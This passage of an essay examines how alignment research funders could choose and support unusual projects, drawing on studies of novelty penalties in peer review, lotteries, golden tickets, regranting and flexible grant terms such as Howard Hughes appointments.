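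The Novo Nordisk result fits this account, since the penalty appeared only after the panels had met. The Harvard result fits it less well, because the individual evaluations were already lower. Both mechanisms may operate, in different settings. Boudreau (2026) notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that few experiments have explored how funders and journals combine individual evaluations into decisions.

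Applicants may also adapt their research to what they think reviewers want, and a funder that reads only the proposals it receives would not see this part of the penalty on novelty. Early-career researchers who reached the ERC's final stage but did not win a grant became less likely to publish highly novel papers in the next five years, while the winners became slightly more likely to. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the unsuccessful applicants learned to avoid novelty, since many of them would be applying again. In a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, a private programme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them.

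### Whether the penalty is too large

Some penalty is surely right, because many risky projects are bad. Franzoni and Veugelers, who want funders to take more risks, acknowledge that plenty of risky or novel proposals have no significant potential for a breakthrough. They also cite Hill and colleagues (2025), who found that the impact of researchers' work falls steeply as they move further from their previous work. A panel that marks down a proposal for making such a move may therefore be predicting its impact correctly. Researchers can also be overconfident about their own ideas. And a project can be highly valuable without being highly risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of the Human Genome Project, which had a very good chance of success when it began.

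Azoulay and Greenblatt nonetheless offer two pieces of evidence that NIH panels penalise risk too heavily. The first is that, on most of the measures, the penalty was larger for new and early-career researchers and for more novel work. Members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to face a smaller penalty, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. A sensible funder would tolerate more risk when reviewers know little about a field or a researcher, because reviewers then have less reason to be confident that a risky project is bad, and more to learn from funding it.

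This pattern is strongest for researchers who left their earlier work, where the penalty was more than 50% steeper among grants of above-average novelty. Novelty made no clear difference to the penalty for disruptiveness. It made a small difference for extreme outcomes, which disappeared when Azoulay and Greenblatt looked only at the most novel quarter of grants. In a later revision, they write that the penalty is sharper for new investigators and "tends to be sharper" for more novel research, which seems a fair summary.

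The second piece of evidence comes from patents. If panels hold risky projects to a higher standard, the risky projects they fund should turn out better than the safe ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked only at grants that the NIH had renewed and counted how often patents cited the resulting papers. When they measured risk by extreme outcomes, the riskiest grants received about 46% more patent citations than grants in the middle of the range. The difference was 36% for departure from earlier work, and the riskiest grants received more than twice as many citations when risk was measured by disruptiveness. The difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion when they measured risk by how far a grant stood apart from its field. The advantage for extreme outcomes disappeared once they controlled for the grants' publications.

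This second argument is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. A grant counts as having extreme outcomes partly because one of its papers was a great success, and such papers naturally attract patents. Also, if risky projects vary more in quality than safe ones, those that clear a given bar will tend to clear it by a wider margin, so their average quality would be higher even if the panel used the same bar for everyone. Showing bias would require comparing the risky and safe grants that only just got through.

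The first argument is more convincing, but it depends on what the funder wants. A funder that needs steady results from nearly every grant can reasonably avoid projects it can't assess. But if it expects a few large successes to make up for many failures, as Karnofsky does, it should be much more concerned that panels are hardest on new people with risky ideas.

### What carries over to alignment funders

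All these studies concern medicine or general academic science, and none includes an alignment funder. Some large alignment grants also go through a much faster process, as Coefficient Giving's grants to Tsimerman's institute and Resolution did.

The problems of averaging and consensus matter less when one or two grantmakers decide, because an enthusiast can fund the project. But there may be nobody to correct their blind spots, and a negative comment may carry even more weight. If a grantmaker with two weeks to decide calls three experts and one raises a serious objection, the easy option is to say no. Alignment is also a small field, so those experts will often work on closely related problems. In the Harvard experiment, reviewers whose specialities were closer to the applicant's gave novel research lower scores.

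Quick decisions probably also depend more on reputation. In the first stage of ERC review, panels have many applications to assess and see only a short proposal and a CV for each. Among highly cited applicants, the penalty for novelty was clear at this stage but not at the second, when the panel read the full proposal. Something similar could happen when a grantmaker spends ten minutes looking up an unknown applicant.

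Asking for preliminary data seems reasonable when a first test is quick. A graduate student who notices something strange in a model with public weights can often run one in days, with far less effort than it takes to grow a protein crystal. The result may protect the student from a reviewer who would otherwise guess whether the idea has merit. The same request would be unfair to a mathematician with a half-formed theory, or to a team that needs a grant before it can get access to a frontier model.

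The NIH findings probably apply most directly to renewals. An alignment team on two-year grants must renew its funding often, and a team that changed direction halfway through a grant will have a thinner record on its new topic. A funder that approved the change should judge the team on what it has learned since, rather than on how much it has published.

A funder could try to measure its own penalty by labelling proposals as novel or risky before anyone scores them, but it would need many proposals. The Alignment Project's first round funded about 7.5% of applications. If 80 of the applications were highly novel, one would expect six to win without a penalty. A penalty like Novo Nordisk's would reduce this to about 5.5, and one like the ERC's to about four. Nobody could distinguish either reduction from chance in a single round, so the funder would have to combine several rounds or pool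 its records with other funders'. It could also compare reviewers' scores before and after they discuss the proposals, which would yield some information from every proposal, including those that lose.

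## Selection rules that give unusual projects a chance

Suppose the foundation with $20 million has two proposals left to consider and enough money to fund one. Five reviewers score each proposal out of 10. An established team that wants to extend its work on monitoring gets 6, 6, 7, 6 and 6, an average of 6.2. The physicist with an idea about training gets 10, 9, 4, 3 and 4, an average of 6.0.

If the foundation funds the proposal with the highest average score, the monitoring team wins. If it funds any proposal that one reviewer champions, say with a score of 9 or more, the physicist wins, because nobody gave the monitoring team more than a 7. In a partial lottery open to every proposal that averages at least 5.5, each has a 50% chance. But if the threshold is 6.1, the physicist can't enter.

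The reviews are identical in all these cases, so the choice of rule alone decides who wins.

### Giving credit for disagreement

A funder could keep using averages but give extra credit for disagreement. The usual measure of disagreement is the variance, the average squared distance between the scores and their mean. It is 0.16 for the monitoring team and 8.4 for the physicist.

For the main experiment in *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to rank projects in groups of four. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but the 30 review scores shown with each project were invented. Because the scores were unrelated to the projects, the experiment could show how much the scores' average and variance each affected the rankings.

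The average score mattered about ten times as much as the variance. But when two projects had the same average, the scientists tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about, and they would accept an average 0.1 points lower for each extra unit of variance. At that rate, the variance in the physicist's scores is worth about 0.8 points, more than enough to close a gap of 0.2. This applies the estimate slightly outside the experiment's conditions, because the experiment used a nine-point scale and many more reviewers. The scientists also showed no particular preference for projects whose reviewers had split into two camps, as the physicist's have.

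Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to four sets of review scores. This changed about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% when they used the preferences of scientists who knew the topic well. They suggest that using variance only to break ties would be a fair approximation, which most funders could easily adopt.

In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then cut one. They tended to cut a project with more disagreement than the ones they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, they did not favour those with more disagreement. If grantmakers behave the same way, they will tend to cut divisive projects first when money is short and won't necessarily restore them when it is plentiful. That is another reason to set the exploration share in advance.

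Only about 9% of the scientists contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in how the NIH makes decisions. More importantly, the experiment shows what scientists would like to fund, not whether divisive projects turn out better.

### One reviewer's right to fund a project

Funders can also let each reviewer fund one proposal whatever the others think, an option known as a golden ticket or wildcard. The Danish Villum Foundation does this in its *Villum Experiment*, which gives grants of up to 2 million kroner (roughly $300,000) for up to two years to proposals that challenge the norm. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of a 21-person panel rate each application independently, and each panel member can cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every application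 that gets one.

Reviewers elsewhere would have plenty of chances to use such a vote. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites data from a Swiss funding call in which 53 of 239 rejected proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

Reviewers who use their wildcards before they know what colleagues think may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway. After the discussion, they may be afraid to support a project that everyone else dislikes. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, describes both problems and adds that some reviewers may never use their wildcards because they don't want to risk their reputations. Wildcards also let personal biases influence funding decisions, so he suggests asking reviewers to justify each one in writing. Because wildcards decide so few grants, a funder could need many years to learn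 whether they work.

Wang tried to get an answer sooner by studying 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang compared rules for selecting which of these papers to accept if the conference had had 10% more places, and judged each rule by how often other researchers cited the chosen papers over about two years.

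The best rule was to continue down the existing ranking and take the papers with the next-highest average scores. On average, these placed 7.75 percentile points higher in the citation rankings (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09) than papers picked for having one unusually keen reviewer. Picking papers with one keen reviewer did no better than drawing lots. Picking the papers reviewers disagreed about most did about 3 points better than picking those with one keen reviewer, but nearly 5 points worse than using the average score.

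One of Wang's checks, which resembles the opening example, compared 698 pairs of rejected papers with the same average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The difference in citations was 0.17 percentile points, which is almost nothing. At least for machine-learning papers, one reviewer's enthusiasm seems to add little to predictions of citations once the average score is known.

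This is the closest evidence to alignment in subject matter, and it should make funders less confident in golden tickets. But Wang studied scores rather than real tickets, and a reviewer with only one ticket might choose more carefully or know something that the score doesn't show. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, and about 30% of the rejected papers had no citation record that Wang could use. Finally, a percentile places a paper that changes the field only slightly above one that does very well, so it understates the results that hits-based funders care about most.

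Wang notes that the published study of Villum's votes relied on interviews and surveys, so it can't settle the matter either. In its 2027 budget request, the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of golden tickets. Until there are results, a funder with a few extra grants to give and no special interest in rare successes should probably fund the runners-up.

### Drawing lots

The argument for a partial lottery is that reviewers can't reliably rank proposals near the funding line, so a draw is more honest and takes less time. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) reviews the best evidence for this, a study by Graves and colleagues of 2,705 proposals to Australia's medical research council. They simulated new panels by repeatedly drawing at random from each proposal's scores, allowing the same score to come up more than once. About 9% of proposals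 won funding every time, 61% never did, and the other 29% won in some simulations but not others.

The same method shows that a gap of 0.2 means little. Redrawing the scores in the opening example this way puts the physicist ahead of the monitoring team 37% of the time and ties them another 8%.

Some funders, including the European Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation, have drawn lots among all proposals above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticizes this design because a proposal can win while a clearly better one loses. If every reviewer gives one proposal a 9 and another a 6, and both pass the threshold, they have the same chance of being funded.

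Other funders avoid this by accepting the best proposals outright, rejecting the worst and drawing lots only for those in between. But a proposal's chance then depends heavily on which side of a boundary it falls. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) give an example with eight proposals and two grants, in which one proposal wins outright and two others draw lots for the second grant. If a reviewer gives a fourth proposal one more point, it joins the draw. Its chance rises from zero to a third, and the chances of the other two fall from a half to a third. Using real scores from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, they found that one point from one reviewer could move a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

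They recommend making the chance of funding rise steadily with the score. Suppose each 0.1 difference between two applicants' average scores makes a difference of 5 percentage points between their chances. If the monitoring team and the physicist were competing for one grant, the team would have a 55% chance and the physicist 45%. If the reviewer who gave the physicist a 3 had given a 2, the physicist's average would fall to 5.8 and the chance of funding to 40%. In an ordinary lottery with a threshold of 6.0, the same change would cut the physicist's chance from 50% to zero.

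None of these designs helps a proposal that most reviewers dislike, because reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw. If they mark down novelty, fewer novel proposals will get in. A lottery is therefore best at protecting unusual projects that reviewers consider respectable but not outstanding.

### Simulated lotteries

A lottery might also help the field as a whole by sending people to places that reviewers would never choose. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, tested this idea with a computer simulation:

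1. A square grid represents a research topic. Each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the value of its result. The program scatters hills over the grid at random.
2. Scientists start on random squares with grants that last from two to seven years.
3. When a grant ends, the square's value goes into the field's running total, and the square becomes worthless because nobody needs the same discovery twice. The scientist then proposes the highest neighbouring square as the next project.
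4. Scientists whose grants have ended compete with newcomers, who propose projects on random squares. The losers leave the field.
5. After 50 simulated years, Avin compares the totals that different funding rules have produced.

| Rule | Whom the funder chooses |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | The candidates on the highest squares. No real funder could do this. |
| Peer review | The candidates on the highest squares, but only among squares close to past or present projects |
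| Lottery | Anyone, at random |
| Mixture | Half by peer review, and half by lottery among projects too unfamiliar to review |
| No newcomers | Everyone who already has a grant |

In some versions of the simulation, a major discovery also makes nearby projects less valuable and creates a new hill somewhere else.

On large grids, the lottery produced more value than peer review. Peer review kept scientists near hills that somebody had already found, while the lottery regularly put them on unexplored ground. The lottery had no such advantage on small grids, presumably because scientists soon came within sight of most of the hills under either rule.

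The result depends on how far reviewers can see. Avin let them judge projects up to two squares from earlier work. He based this distance partly on the Harvard experiment, where scores fell steeply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new. Peer review improved when reviewers could see further, but the mixture still did slightly better when they could see four or five squares away.

"Large" here means at least 100 by 100 squares, or 10,000 possible projects. Avin thinks this may be too few for a topic as broad as new cancer treatments. Alignment as a whole could well be that broad, but a single agenda such as chain-of-thought monitoring probably isn't. If the model is right, lotteries make more sense for an open call than for a call within one agenda.

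But the simulation strongly favours the lottery by immediately replacing anyone who loses with a newcomer whose idea comes from a random part of the grid. Real newcomers often learn their ideas from the people already there. In *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, Sakamoto (2023) modified the simulation so that scientists leave only after two rounds without doing any research. He could also vary the share of newcomers who come from other fields. The other newcomers start on the same square as an existing scientist, as a student starts in a supervisor's lab.

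Sakamoto gave part of the budget to the five most productive of 20 scientists and divided the rest either among five lottery winners or equally among all 20 ("baseline funding"). When every newcomer came from another field, the two methods did equally well, and it was best to award roughly 60–80% of the money by competition. When no newcomer did, equal funding was clearly better in the long run. It gave scientists in an unexplored area a small steady income, so they could survive until they reached a hill, whereas under the lottery a run of bad luck forced them out first. Equal funding kept a clear lead until about 20% of newcomers came from other fields. Beyond that, the lottery was very slightly ahead.

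Alignment attracts many people from other fields, including the economists and physicists in the Alignment Project's first round, so the choice may not matter much on this model. It would matter more if most newcomers came through a few training programmes and learned the same agendas. Sakamoto also assumed that half the money buys half the research. He acknowledges that a very small grant might buy none, so equal funding would suit theorists better than teams that need a minimum amount of funding to work.

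Both models leave out differences in ability between scientists. If some are much better at research than others, and reviewers can tell which ones, a lottery and equal funding both look worse.

### Results from real lotteries

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery for its small research grants in 2022. Its fellows check that proposals are good enough, and a draw picks the winners from the roughly 60% that pass. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in the latest round. Asian and British Asian researchers rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders.

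Their share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the change. So the lottery seems to have worked mainly by changing who applied, although other things may also have changed after 2022. This may be the most useful finding so far for an alignment funder that wants to hear from strangers, though the funder would have more proposals to read. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see what the research achieved.

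New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants by lottery since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compares winners with losers who had passed the same review, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anything from a third lower to almost 40% higher. The effect on citations was just as unclear. The study tested how funding affects researchers, not whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel. The lottery also doesn't seem to have saved applicants time, since a survey cited by Sakamoto found that they spent as long on their proposals as before.

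The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2022) planned a more direct comparison for 2022 to 2024. Its panels would judge applications as usual, but would also sort the same applications into fundable, unfundable and a grey zone, and the foundation would draw winners at random from the grey zone. Some applications would win under both systems, and the foundation intended to compare the quality, impact and diversity of the two sets of winners. An alignment funder could copy this design, but with 30 or 40 grey-zone proposals a year, it would have to pool several years of results to learn much.

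### Handing the decision to one person

A funder can also bypass the panel through regranting, in which it gives individuals their own budgets and lets them make grants with little or no further approval. The foundation in the example might give ten researchers $200,000 each. The $2 million total is a tenth of its budget, so the damage would be limited even if all ten chose badly.

If one of the two reviewers excited about the physicist's proposal were a regrantor, the physicist could get the money within days. The monitoring team might get nothing, because all five reviewers thought its proposal was fine but none was excited about it. So regranting suits cheap projects that a few people love, but not a team that needs $8 million to start.

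Regrantors can also find people who would never have applied. But they may fund their friends, or people who think as they do. If the foundation picks ten regrantors from the same two labs, they may all hold similar views and fund less varied work than a good panel would. To reduce this risk, the foundation could choose regrantors who disagree with each other, forbid grants to their own employers, and publish every grant with the reason for it.

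A programme manager with wide discretion has similar freedom but usually works for the funder and has more money to spend. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, programme directors see the reviews but make the choices themselves. Wang reports that Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that these directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or described as creative. The projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the directors did better than a lottery or a simple ranking would have with the same money. Energy projects also tend to have targets that a director can check, such as a battery's cost or efficiency, while alignment projects often lack such targets.

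### How two alignment funders choose

The Alignment Project uses a conventional review with some unusual features. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets and explain more clearly how the work would help. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and chose 60.

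About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and six in ten of those won a grant, so roughly 95% of rejections came at the first stage. If the process screens out unusual projects, it probably screens out most of them there, though this is an inference from the numbers because the institute has not published the scores. Innovation is one of the five criteria, which should help. But a strange idea from a newcomer could easily score badly on the other four, because its relevance is hard to see, nobody has tried the method, it suggests no immediate action and the team has no record in alignment.

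The help staff give shortlisted applicants probably favours outsiders, such as an economist with a good idea who may not know how alignment researchers expect a proposal to look. It could also make proposals more conventional if applicants learn to describe every project as a path to a result the staff already want. The moderation board could help or hurt unusual projects, depending on whether it backs proposals that divided the experts or settles on those that nobody objects to.

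A lottery like the British Academy's would suit this programme badly. If 60% of the 800 applications passed a threshold, 480 would compete for 60 grants, and even the best would have only a one-in-eight chance. A cheaper experiment would be to add ten places to the shortlist and let ten first-stage reviewers fill one each. Since these proposals would still face the full review, a bad choice would use up some staff time but not a grant. The institute could add another ten places for the proposals with the next-highest average scores and compare the two groups' results.

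Coefficient Giving relies much more on individual judgement. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker leading the investigation, and the foundation says it wants the people with the most context to make the decisions.

The five reviewers in the opening example can roughly illustrate how this affects a divisive proposal. If they worked there, one chosen at random would investigate and another would sign off, each approving anything they would score 6 or more. The monitoring team would always get its grant. The physicist would get one only if both enthusiasts were picked, which happens one time in ten. If the second person usually trusts the first, the physicist's chance could be as high as four in ten. A majority vote of all five would always reject the physicist.

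This rule probably gives unusual projects a better chance than a committee would, once someone has begun to investigate them. They are more likely to fail earlier, when staff are short of time. The foundation says it cut steps especially for grants "clearly above our bar", which unfamiliar ideas seldom are at first. It has also started Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to found ambitious AI safety organisations. This could bring in new approaches, although the foundation sees particular promise in staff at the leading AI companies, who may share many of the field's existing assumptions.

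Coefficient Giving could reduce the risk at the early stage by giving each grantmaker a small yearly budget to spend without a second signature, but only on applicants the foundation has never funded. It could also list the proposals that one grantmaker wanted to fund and a colleague turned down. Some of those applicants will find money elsewhere, and in a few years the foundation could judge from their results whether requiring a second signature had mostly stopped bad grants or good ones.

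## Grant terms and lab practices that let researchers follow a surprise

A selection rule that favours unusual projects can only get them started. Suppose the physicist with the idea about training wins a two-year grant and, five months in, sees a model do something the theory didn't predict. Whether anyone investigates will depend on how freely the physicist can spend the remaining money, and on what happens at renewal if the investigation finds nothing useful.

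*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but unanimously disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. This required newly introduced DNA to find its matching sequence in the whole genome, and they thought the chance of that was vanishingly small. The NIH funded the grant anyway and strongly advised him to drop the third project, but he put almost all his effort into it.

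In 1980, reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health advised Mario Capecchi to drop his gene-targeting project, but he used his grant to pursue it anyway. By 1984 he had strong evidence that the method worked, and the review of his renewal application began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the work, which lets researchers breed mice that lack a chosen gene.

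The DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41* describes the decision as a gamble with Capecchi's research funding, and he wrote that without strong data in time, his NIH money "would have come to an abrupt end". So he could change his priorities but had no protection if he failed. We can't tell from his story how many other scientists took similar advice and dropped a good idea, or how many gambled and lost their laboratories.

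### Why early failure has to be safe

Gustavo Manso, one of the economists who tell Capecchi's story, had worked out what kind of contract encourages people to take such gambles. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), he models a person who works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the person can use a conventional method, try a new one or do no work, and the employer can influence the choice only through rewards.

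This example uses made-up numbers for a two-year grant. The conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method has an even chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise it never succeeds. A first attempt with it therefore has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, the researcher uses it again in the second year, and otherwise goes back to the conventional method.

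Trying the new method first averages 1.02 successes over the two years, compared with 1 for using the conventional method throughout, so the funder should slightly prefer exploration. But the researcher cares about rewarded successes, and the table shows how their average number depends on the grant terms.

| Terms of the grant | Conventional method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success earns the same reward | 1.00 | 1.02 |
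| The grant ends if the first year fails | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Only a success in the second year earns a reward | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Ending the grant after one bad year is enough to make the conventional method more attractive. Rewarding only late success makes exploration much more attractive, because the researcher can use the first year to find out which method to use in the second. It also gives the researcher a reason to work in the first year, since someone who did nothing that year would have only a 50% chance of a reward.

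Manso found that the best contract for exploration pays more for a failure followed by a success than for a success followed by a failure. In this example, a researcher who sticks to the conventional method has a 25% chance of succeeding and then failing, compared with 8% for one who tries the new method first, so that sequence suggests the researcher played safe. Two failures are slightly more likely for the researcher who explores (30% against 25%), and Manso found that even they may deserve more pay than a success followed by a failure. However, someone who did no work would also have two failures, so a funder needs some way to check that the work was done.

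The researcher also needs prompt feedback. If nobody could tell whether the new method had worked until the end of the second year, the researcher would have to use it for both years or not at all. Using it for both years would yield only 0.8 successes on average, so trying it would no longer be worthwhile.

Finally, the funder has to commit in advance to keep paying after a failed first year. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop, and a researcher who expects this will play it safe from the start. But Manso doesn't rule out threatening to end a grant, because the threat discourages idleness as well as exploration, and either effect can be larger.

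Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation*, tested these ideas with a laboratory task where people had to choose between exploring and repeating what worked. Pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success led to more innovation and better results than either a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The threat of termination reduced innovation, but a payment on leaving offset some of that effect. Manso points out in *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) that tenure offers academics similar protection.

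The model and the experiment are about pay, while researchers often care more about their reputation and keeping their team together. The argument probably still applies, because losing a grant threatens both.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real laboratories concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit that funds biomedical researchers. It funds people instead of projects, so its investigators can drop an idea that isn't working without asking anyone. In the years that Azoulay and colleagues studied, most investigators had an initial term of five years. Those who lost their appointment kept some funding for two more years while they looked for other money.

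The first review was lenient in practice as well as in policy. About 16% of investigators lost their appointment at the end of the first term, compared with 28% at the end of the second. Publishing more highly cited papers made renewal more likely at the second review but not at the first. For each review, investigators submitted only a short plan and their five best papers from the previous five years. They also met other investigators every year and got detailed comments from leading scientists.

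Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on ordinary grants, mainly from the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators before appointment. By their preferred estimate, the appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most highly cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

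The extra failures are weaker evidence of bolder research than Azoulay and colleagues suggest. They argue that more talented scientists would be expected to produce more successes but not more failures. However, someone who publishes more papers will tend to publish more bad ones too. By one of their methods, which measures papers and failures on roughly the same basis, the investigators published 26% more papers and 31% more failures, so failures were barely a larger share of their work. The investigators' topics also changed more after the appointment than the prize winners' topics did over the same period, which is better evidence of exploration.

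### How much the comparison can show

The largest doubt is about selection, because the Howard Hughes panels may have chosen people who were about to do outstanding work anyway. Before their appointment, the investigators averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting can correct for differences recorded in the data, but not for what the panels learned by studying each candidate's plans in depth.

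The science-policy blog Nintil compares the problem to choosing fund managers. Some managers with excellent records were just lucky, and only the skilled ones will keep doing well. If the Howard Hughes panels could detect skill that the statistics didn't capture, the prize winners would fall behind regardless of their grant terms. Azoulay and colleagues also made a simpler comparison of the changes in each group, which puts the increase in top papers at about 44% instead of 96%. They prefer the larger estimate because the simpler method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths.

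The investigators also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Azoulay and colleagues add that the programme might be hard to expand, since it accepts only exceptional scientists and its reviews take up a lot of other leading scientists' time. Because the investigators received long appointments, freedom, advice and money together, the comparison can't show whether the long appointments mattered more than the rest.

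A smaller NIH programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, gives selected scientists five years of funding and wide freedom. Nintil describes an official evaluation of 35 early winners, in which experts rated the winners' best papers above those of unsuccessful finalists. But the awards were so expensive that the winners' work received fewer total citations than the work funded by most sets of ordinary grants of the same total cost. A funder hoping for a few great successes may not mind this, because total citations mostly reflect ordinary papers.

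In an earlier evaluation of the Pioneer Award, seven of the 21 winners questioned said they had changed their plans, and six thought their projects had failed. About 80% of unsuccessful applicants still pursued their ideas at least partly, with other grants or without funding. So some of what a flexible grant appears to achieve would have happened without it, though perhaps more slowly.

### What a change of direction costs

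Freedom to change direction is valuable only if researchers sometimes benefit from using it. Hill and colleagues found that scientists' work has less impact when they move away from their previous research. They call this the "pivot penalty", and it appears across fields and career stages, among more and less productive scientists, and under different funding arrangements. Taken at face value, this suggests that a funder should hesitate before encouraging anyone to change course.

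In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer suggests that the benefits of pivoting may need more attention, that the rewards may arrive at a different time, and that the results may partly reflect changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questions the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis.

An average over all changes of direction also combines very different cases. A team that investigates an odd result in its own experiment keeps its equipment, code and much of its expertise, while someone who moves to a new field for the funding may have to start almost from nothing. The average therefore probably overstates the penalty for following a surprise.

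For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers. Almost all mentioned serendipity as a reason, and several said it had begun with a failure. Collaborators also led people in new directions. Institutions required some changes, such as when they moved malaria researchers onto COVID.

Many interviewees who had changed direction said that their funding gave them "protected space" to do so. One compared some funders to trains, which can only go where the track leads, and others to jeeps, which can explore. The interviews can't establish how much difference a flexible grant makes, because they covered only 21 people, who were explaining their own decisions. Coburn suggests that funders test this with an experiment in which some grants follow the usual rules and others encourage researchers to follow their findings wherever they lead.

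Caetano Reis e Sousa's laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London extensively pursued a surprising result. He told the magazine The Scientist that his team was studying Gc globulin, a protein that clears up debris from damaged cells. Mice engineered to lack it resisted tumours. Then ordinary mice that shared cages with them became resistant too, which made no sense if lacking the protein directly caused the resistance.

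Mice eat one another's droppings, so the team suspected gut bacteria, and transplanting the bacteria confirmed it. Gc globulin also binds vitamin D, and ordinary mice fed a diet rich in the vitamin resisted tumours better too. Reis e Sousa says he never expected to work on this, and credits both his team's openness and grants that were not restrictive. A strict project grant might have paid for the discovery that the ordinary mice were behaving oddly, but not for the work that explained it.

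### Terms a funder can write

An alignment funder could give a team similar freedom without copying the whole Howard Hughes programme. The table gives possible wording for a three-year grant. The amounts and dates are only starting points.

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Redirecting money | The team may spend up to a quarter of its budget, including computing credits, on questions outside the proposal, and will tell the funder within a month. The funder will answer requests for larger changes within two weeks. |
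| Follow-up fund | Any researcher may request up to $20,000 to investigate an unexpected result. The application is one page, and one grantmaker decides within a week. |
| Review | After 12 months the team and two outside experts discuss what it has learned. This doesn't affect the grant unless work has stopped. The funder decides on renewal after 30 months, from the team's five most important results. |
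| Winding down | If the funder doesn't renew the grant, it pays salaries for six more months and asks the team to write up what it tried. |

The main argument for letting teams redirect money is that they are usually the first to know when the original plan is no longer good. Capping the redirected share at a quarter reduces the loss if a team drifts towards work that mainly makes AI more capable. The funder can also name kinds of work that always need permission.

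Changing a project's direction can harm the portfolio even when it is good for the project. Suppose only one team in the portfolio does work that doesn't depend on readable reasoning, and that team finds something fascinating about readable reasoning. The team may be right to pursue it, but the funder is then left with no project that avoids that dependence. If the team reports the change within a month, the funder can look for someone to take over the abandoned question.

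Azoulay and colleagues note that the NIH can defend its decisions to Congress more easily when it funds projects instead of individuals. A government programme such as the Alignment Project may also have to explain why it paid for work that wasn't in the proposal. Agreeing at the start that a fixed share of the grant can go to unplanned work would make this easier to explain, because following a surprise would then be one of the grant's purposes.

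The idea of a follow-up fund comes from Russell Funk, a sociologist who studies science at the University of Minnesota. He told The Scientist that small grants could pay for researchers to follow up unexpected observations that fall outside their existing grants. Teams that can already redirect a quarter of their budget would seldom need this money. The fund would be more useful to people with rigid grants or no grant, such as the graduate student who saw a model do something strange.

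These small awards need quick review. The NIH takes at least three months to review an application, longer than many follow-up experiments on a language model would last. If the foundation with $20 million made 50 of these awards, they would cost $1 million, or 5% of its budget. Perhaps 45 of the results would be artefacts or too minor to pursue. Spread over the other five, the $1 million comes to $200,000 each, which seems reasonable if even one leads to a new line of research.

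There are two good objections to such a fund. The first is that deciding on fifty requests takes staff time, even if each is only a page long. Grantmakers could reduce this work by approving any request that describes the result clearly, explains why it was unexpected and proposes a test that could show it to be an error. The second is that $20,000 may not be enough to repeat an experiment on a very large model. This has no cheap solution, though free access to an AI company's models might sometimes be worth more to the researcher than the money.

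Choosing the review date is harder. In the Howard Hughes comparison, the two groups did about equally well for three years after the appointments, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who had judged them after two years would have seen no benefit. But transformative AI could arrive within five years, so an alignment funder can't simply copy the Howard Hughes terms.

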